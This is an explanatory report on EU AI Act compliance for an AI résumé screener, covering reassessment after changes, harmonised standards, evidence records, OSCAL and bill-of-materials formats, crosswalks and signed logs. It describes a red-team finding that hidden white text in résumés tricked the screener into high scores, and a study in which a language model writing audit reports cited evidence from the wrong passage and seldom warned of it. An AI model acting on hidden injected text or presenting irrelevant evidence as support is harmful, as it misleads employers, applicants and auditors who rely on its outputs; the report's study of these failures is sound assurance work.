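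Internal control is cheap and quick, and the vendor knows its product better than an outsider would. But the vendor also chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the product passed. In conformity assessment terms, the result is a first-party declaration, not a certification. A CE mark on a hiring screener therefore does not show that anyone independent has examined it.

Authorities can check the file later. A provider that breaks the high-risk rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents through the national authority that supervises the system. (If the model's developer also sold the screener, the Commission's AI Office would supervise it instead.)

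These powers are a deterrent only if authorities have the staff and skill to use them. New York City's weak enforcement of its bias-audit law suggests that they may not.

### Changes that require a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under this definition, the results for the screener would probably be as follows.

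| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The employer raises the cut-off within a range that the vendor assessed | No, because the vendor planned for it |
| The vendor rewrites the prompt without a prior plan, and the impact ratio falls below its threshold | Yes, because the change affects compliance |
| The vendor adopts a newer model under a plan in the original file, and it passes the planned tests | Probably not |
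| The employer uses the screener to decide whom to make redundant | Yes, because the purpose has changed |
| The model's host alters the model without notice | Yes, if the change affects compliance, but the vendor may not know about it |
| The warehouse installs robots and the supervisor's job changes | No, because the system is the same |

The plan in the third row resembles the change control plans that the FDA authorises for medical devices. The Act explicitly exempts planned changes only in systems that continue to learn after sale, so a vendor that swaps models would have to rely on the general definition.

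In the redundancy example, the employer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The vendor must give the employer technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing.

Only the monitoring duties would apply to the warehouse with robots.

A system already on the market on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the Act until its design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls this being "substantially modified", and the original Act's preamble treats the two terms as equivalent in substance. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a vendor that sells one copy of version 2.1 in November 2027 could keep selling that version to new customers without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

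### The standards so far

The Act uses words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", and European technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write them at the European Commission's request. Once the Official Journal cites such a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, public authorities would then have to prove that the system does not comply.

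Only one of the standards, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, has reached this stage. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents it as a clearer way to show conformity with Article 17. The Commission wanted a new standard because the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the Act's.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October.

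The presumption is of limited benefit to the vendor. The European Commission's request to the standards organisations describes it as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17, although the Omnibus also refers to a presumption for providers' obligations. Either way, a good quality management system creates no presumption that the screener treats women fairly or resists hidden text.

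The standards closer to the three activities were still drafts when Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed their status.

| Draft | Subject | Status on 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public consultation until 20 August |
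| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has clauses on test plans, test reports and the review of information after sale, so an auditor using it could ask how a vendor chose an impact ratio of 0.80 or 0.70. The draft also states that the "state of the art" need not include research that is still experimental, which a vendor might cite to justify leaving out newer methods, such as correcting attack success rates for the judge's errors.

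The bias draft could matter more to job applicants. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, gives the draft's full title as *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. A shared way to measure bias would help employers compare vendors even if the standard set no limit on bias.

Few outsiders can see how the committees settle such questions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a 27 November request that the Commission be more open about that work.

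The vendor must comply with Article 10 even if the Official Journal has not cited a bias standard by 2 December 2027. In that case, its technical file must describe the methods it used instead.

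## Turning test results into records that auditors and compliance software can use

Many organisations track laws and standards in compliance software, which contains a library of controls drawn from those laws and standards and from the organisation's own policies. Staff attach evidence to each control, such as a policy document or a test report. Each control typically also has an owner, a status and an expiry date for the evidence, so a manager can see on one screen which controls need work. This arrangement suits a control such as "an analyst reruns the 500 stored résumés every month", because the analyst either did so or didn't, but it suits the results of those reruns much less well.

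### How a result becomes a status

Much of this software comes from information security, where many checks have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether every administrator's account requires a second login step. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.3*, a vendor's summary of US government guidance, describes how assessors break a control into statements and judge each one "satisfied or other than satisfied".

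A bias test produces a table of rates, a red team describes failures, and a drift monitor raises alerts. To turn any of these into a status, someone has to choose a criterion and a way to combine several results. In MITRE's *HDF Results*, a format for security test data, the worst result determines a requirement's status unless an unexpired override, such as a waiver, is in place.

Using the worst result makes sense for login settings and for the employer's claim that none of 200 listed attacks succeeds, but it works badly for drift alerts. If a monthly check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the software keeps a year of results, the control has a 46% chance of showing a failure when nothing has changed. A bias audit with many small groups has the same problem.

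A control test can also have a closed status even if nobody ran it. According to *Export OSCAL Assessment Results*, a help page for ServiceNow's compliance product, users can export a results file once at least one control test is closed, and "Closed Skipped" counts as closed. An auditor who receives such a file still has to check whether it contains any completed tests.

### Three records from the running example

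A usable evidence record includes the details an auditor needs to interpret, trace and check a result. The table gives one record for each activity. The red-team finding and the dates are new, and most of the other figures come from earlier examples.

| Field | Bias table | Red-team finding | Drift alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | Screener 2.1, cut-off 70 | Screener 2.1, cut-off 70 | Screener 2.1, cut-off 70 |
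| Claim | Women advance at no less than four-fifths of the men's rate | None of 200 listed attacks succeeds within ten attempts | Applicants' experience is similar to that at approval |
| Criterion, set in February | Impact ratio of at least 0.80 | No unqualified résumé scores 70 or more | PSI below 0.10 |
| Population | Applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs, March to August | Résumés that one applicant could submit | Applicants for the same jobs in October |
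| Sample size | 400 men and 400 women | 200 attacks, ten attempts each | 200 applicants, compared with 450 in the reference period |
| Result with uncertainty | 0.84 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.98) | Hidden white text worked in 4 of 10 attempts (95% interval 12% to 74%), and the other 199 attacks failed | 0.38, when chance alone would give about 0.01 |
| Exclusions | 100 applicants of unknown sex, of whom 46 advanced | Attacks that provoke insults or leak personal details | Applications that the software could not open |
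| Tester | The employer's analyst | A red team that the vendor hired | An automatic monitor and a named manager |
| Date | 5 September | 12 September | 1 November |
| Response | The employer keeps the screener and plans a larger sample | The vendor strips invisible text in version 2.2 | Recruiters grade 100 new résumés and agree with the screener on 87, compared with 88 of 100 before |
| Retest | In March, or when the version changes | The same attack fails in all 50 attempts on version 2.2 | The employer repeats the bias test in November |

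If the employer recorded only "pass" for the bias test, a reader would not know that the long-run ratio could plausibly be as low as 0.72, or that the analyst had left out 100 people. The record should also link to the number of people in each group who applied and who advanced. With those counts, an auditor can apply a different criterion or calculate the ratio for Black women, which was also 0.72 in the earlier example.

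In the red-team record, the status would change from "fail" to "pass" after the retest, even though the two results concern different versions. The red team ran the other 199 attacks only on version 2.1, so the claim about all 200 remains untested for version 2.2. After 50 failed attempts, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is still about 6%. If the record showed only "pass", nobody would know that applicants could have used hidden text before the fix, or think to search the old résumés for it.

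The drift alert has no single correct status. The mix of applicants clearly changed, which fails the criterion, but the recruiters found little sign that screening got worse. Their check was fairly weak, because samples of 100 résumés often miss substantial declines in screening quality. The next reviewer could not tell this if the manager only marked the alert "closed".

### What the formats can hold

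A shared format would let different programs read these records. New York City has no such format for its bias audits, and researchers had to gather inconsistent files from employers' websites by hand. Several existing formats could hold parts of the three records.

| Format | Made for | What it holds well | What needs another document |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAL assessment results | Reports on whether controls work | Tester, dates, findings, risks, expiry | Large tables of rates, full attack logs |
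| CycloneDX and SPDX | Inventories of software components | Models, datasets, licences, dependencies | Tests of the finished screener on the employer's applicants |
| Model card | Readable descriptions of a model | Intended use and known limits | Individual test runs, fixes and retests |
| Evaluation log | Results of test runs | Settings, scores, individual outputs | The claim, the response and the retest |

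The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leads the development of the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). Version 1.2.3 is the latest release listed in NIST's *OSCAL Blog Posts*, a page last updated in September 2026. It fixed security problems without changing what the files can contain. NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer* explains that every results file refers to an assessment plan. The plan is a natural place to record a criterion set before testing. The results file can also record who did the assessment, what they observed and when the results expire.

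OSCAL files are less suited to the numbers in a bias test. Users can add their own properties, but NIST's reference for an early version describes a property's value as "a simple scalar value", or a list of them. A property can easily hold the ratio of 0.84, but a full table of groups, counts and intervals would probably have to be an attachment.

Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, propose 16 extra properties for AI, including the metric, the threshold, the reason for the threshold and whether a failure should halt the process. Their software reads these from a policy file, runs the checks during model training, and writes an OSCAL results file. If a check fails, the software also opens an item for someone to fix. The lead author founded the company that develops the software. The researchers have not tried it on language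 models.

The paper's own test shows why a record must define what it measures. On a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, it reports a gender ratio of 0.818, which passes the 0.80 threshold. Elsewhere it gives "positive" rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. "Positive" may mean a bad credit risk here, since 30% of the borrowers in this dataset are bad risks. In that case the ratio of the favourable rates would be 0.90. Neither ratio matches 0.818, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The results file had passed NIST's format check, which covers a file's structure but not the meaning of its numbers.

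CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for a software bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a program's components. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) notes that standards for these inventories did not capture the full complexity of AI systems. Both formats now have fields for AI, but Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026) say in *AIGen* that there are still few practical tools for producing compliant records automatically.

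These inventories are most useful for the first field of an evidence record, the system version. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) extends CycloneDX with a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. An organisation that has the model file can use the hash to confirm which version it tested, but the résumé screener's vendor can't, because it only rents its model.

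The quality of an inventory also depends on its sources. The generator in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) builds CycloneDX records from public pages, including the developer's model card, so it cannot supply anything the developer left out of those pages. *AIBoMGen* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot verify claims about performance or fairness when the training process leaves no cryptographic evidence.

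### A shared schema for evaluation results

Evaluation logs come closest to recording how a test ran. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common schema for these logs, with programs that convert them from three widely used testing tools, HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI. To show why the details of a test run matter, the paper cites LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge benchmark because different testing software produced them.

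Each record shows who ran the test, whether they developed the model, how they accessed it, and which settings they used. It also specifies whether a lower score is better and can include measures of uncertainty. An optional second file stores each prompt and answer.

Those answers can reveal faults that are not visible in a score. When Batzner and colleagues reran published tests of three models on 14 benchmarks, they found that one model's official score of zero came from empty answers. Their own run produced real answers and a low score above zero. An auditor who had only the official score would have concluded that the model was bad at the task.

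The schema accepts incomplete records so that it can include older results, and many are very incomplete. The collection covers 22,235 models and 31 reporting formats. Averaged across those formats, the records fill in these fields at the following rates:

| Field | Share of records that fill it in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
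| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature, which controls randomness | 23% |

A schema makes missing details easy to see but cannot recover them, so the employer should require its tester to fill in the fields at the time of the test.

### Use by auditors

US government agencies use OSCAL in their security work. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues say that FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, requires it. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs was the first federal agency to submit a system security plan in OSCAL, well before a July 2026 deadline. In April 2026, NIST trained security assessors and auditors to use OSCAL (Iorga and Xiao, *From Security Compliance to Resilience*, 2026).

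There is much less evidence that auditors use OSCAL for AI tests. The adopters mentioned on NIST's blog work on security approvals, software development and voting technology. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues acknowledge that regulators do not yet recognise the format for checking AI systems. For now, an employer should ask which files its auditor can read before paying for software that exports OSCAL.

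NIST's *Open Security Controls Assessment Language OSCAL* says automation can cut audits "from months to just minutes". That is plausible for collecting and comparing security records, but an auditor of the screener would still need time to decide whether 0.80 was a reasonable threshold and whether the 800 applicants resemble future ones.

### One record for several frameworks

Compliance software often includes a crosswalk, a table that links requirements in one framework to similar requirements in others. Version 1.2.0 of OSCAL added a format for these mappings, according to release notes on SourceForge (2025). Crosswalks can save a lot of work. In *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5*, The Art of Service links one security control to ten in other frameworks and tells customers that evidence for any of them "is the starting point here rather than new work".

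A starting point may cover only part of a requirement or none of it. The employer's bias record could contribute to several frameworks in different ways.

| Requirement | What the bias record contributes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's annual bias audit | Selection rates for men and women | An independent auditor, and rates by race and by race and sex combined |
| EU AI Act, Article 9: testing against preset thresholds | An example of a metric and threshold | The vendor's own tests before sale, including tests for other risks |
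| EU AI Act, Article 15: resistance to attack | Nothing | Red-team results |
| ISO/IEC 42001: monitoring AI systems in use | Proof that the employer measured its screener | Proof that it does so regularly and follows its other procedures |

Software that copied a "pass" along all these links would mark four requirements as satisfied, including one that the record does not address at all.

Published crosswalks contain links that could produce this error. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues map both the EU AI Act's article on transparency and its article on human oversight to the same ISO/IEC 42001 heading, "Transparency". Their table is meant only to show how the frameworks overlap, but if software used it to transfer evidence between them, a clear user manual could count as evidence of human oversight when nobody had checked whether recruiters notice bad scores.

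The employer can avoid this by having someone approve each link between a record and a requirement, with a sentence on which part of the requirement the record supports. The tester can then run the test once without anyone assuming it satisfies every framework.

### Signed records that leave people out

A tester can protect a record by calculating its hash and signing the hash with a private digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the record and whether it has changed since. A tamper-evident log also links the hashes of successive records, so if someone removes or rewrites an old record, the later hashes no longer match. Someone outside the organisation should keep copies of the log's latest hash, because otherwise the log's operator could rewrite the whole log unnoticed.

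To prove that it set its criterion before collecting any results, the employer can add the test plan's hash to such a log in February. It would also record every test it starts, so an auditor could ask what happened to any test without a result. A dated signature on the final report, like those the EU AI Act requires, would not establish when the employer chose the criterion.

None of this shows that a record is complete. Suppose the screener's software could not open another 50 applications, 40 from women and 10 from men, and rejected them automatically. If the analyst's spreadsheet leaves them out, its signature is still valid, but it shows an impact ratio of 0.84. With them included, 168 of 440 women and 200 of 410 men advanced, and the ratio is 0.78, below the threshold.

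Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that if a record does not declare its scope, an auditor may use it only to draw conclusions about the part that someone observed. They also want each audit report to state what share of its important records declare their scope. In the web-page example they cite, the operator had to exclude 82 of 3,413 addresses because its software might have read only part of each page.

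For the screener, checking the spreadsheet against the employer's recruitment system would reveal the 50 missing applications.

### Evidence from the wrong case

A record can be complete and unaltered but belong to a different claim from the one it is used to support. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested whether a language model that writes audit reports would detect this mismatch. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote 600 reports, covering 60 passages from AI laws and policies under ten conditions each. The conditions differed only in the evidence supplied with the passage.

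In one condition, the evidence was key sentences and notes from the passage. In another, it was a description of the internal activity of a second small model, Gemma 2 2B, as that model processed the passage. A third condition combined both. In a control condition, Yoo supplied internal evidence from a different passage without telling the report-writing model. Reviewers gave each of the 240 reports from these four conditions a score from 1 to 5, using answers they had prepared from the passages alone.

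| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences and notes from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal activity | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal activity from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The model cited the wrong evidence almost as often as the right evidence, averaging 9.65 items per report compared with 10.13. Of the 60 reports with wrong evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, and only three of those warned that the evidence was weak. The model could still read the passage, so it often reached a sound conclusion and then cited irrelevant material to support it.

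The figure of 39 is uncertain because all 39 reports scored exactly 4 for correctness, and two reviewers scoring the same reports gave the same correctness score only 48% of the time. A slightly stricter reviewer could have produced a much lower count. The study also used one small model to write the reports and did not test human auditors, so it doesn't show how often newer models or people make this mistake. The misuse itself is clear, because all the internal evidence in that condition came from the wrong passage.

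Yoo's software also checked that every cited item existed in the evidence supplied, but reports with the wrong evidence could pass this check perfectly. Compliance software that checks only whether a control has a file attached has the same weakness.

Some vendors already use AI to review compliance evidence. NIST's blog describes ComplySyncATO, a product for US federal security approvals, which uses AI to evaluate statements about controls and find gaps. Its developers say it is meant to help reviewers, not replace them.

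An employer can test such a tool with Yoo's method, for example by replacing the attachments in 20 evidence records with similar ones from an older version of the screener or a different job. If the tool approves any of the altered records, someone at the employer needs to open the attachments and check that they match the claims.
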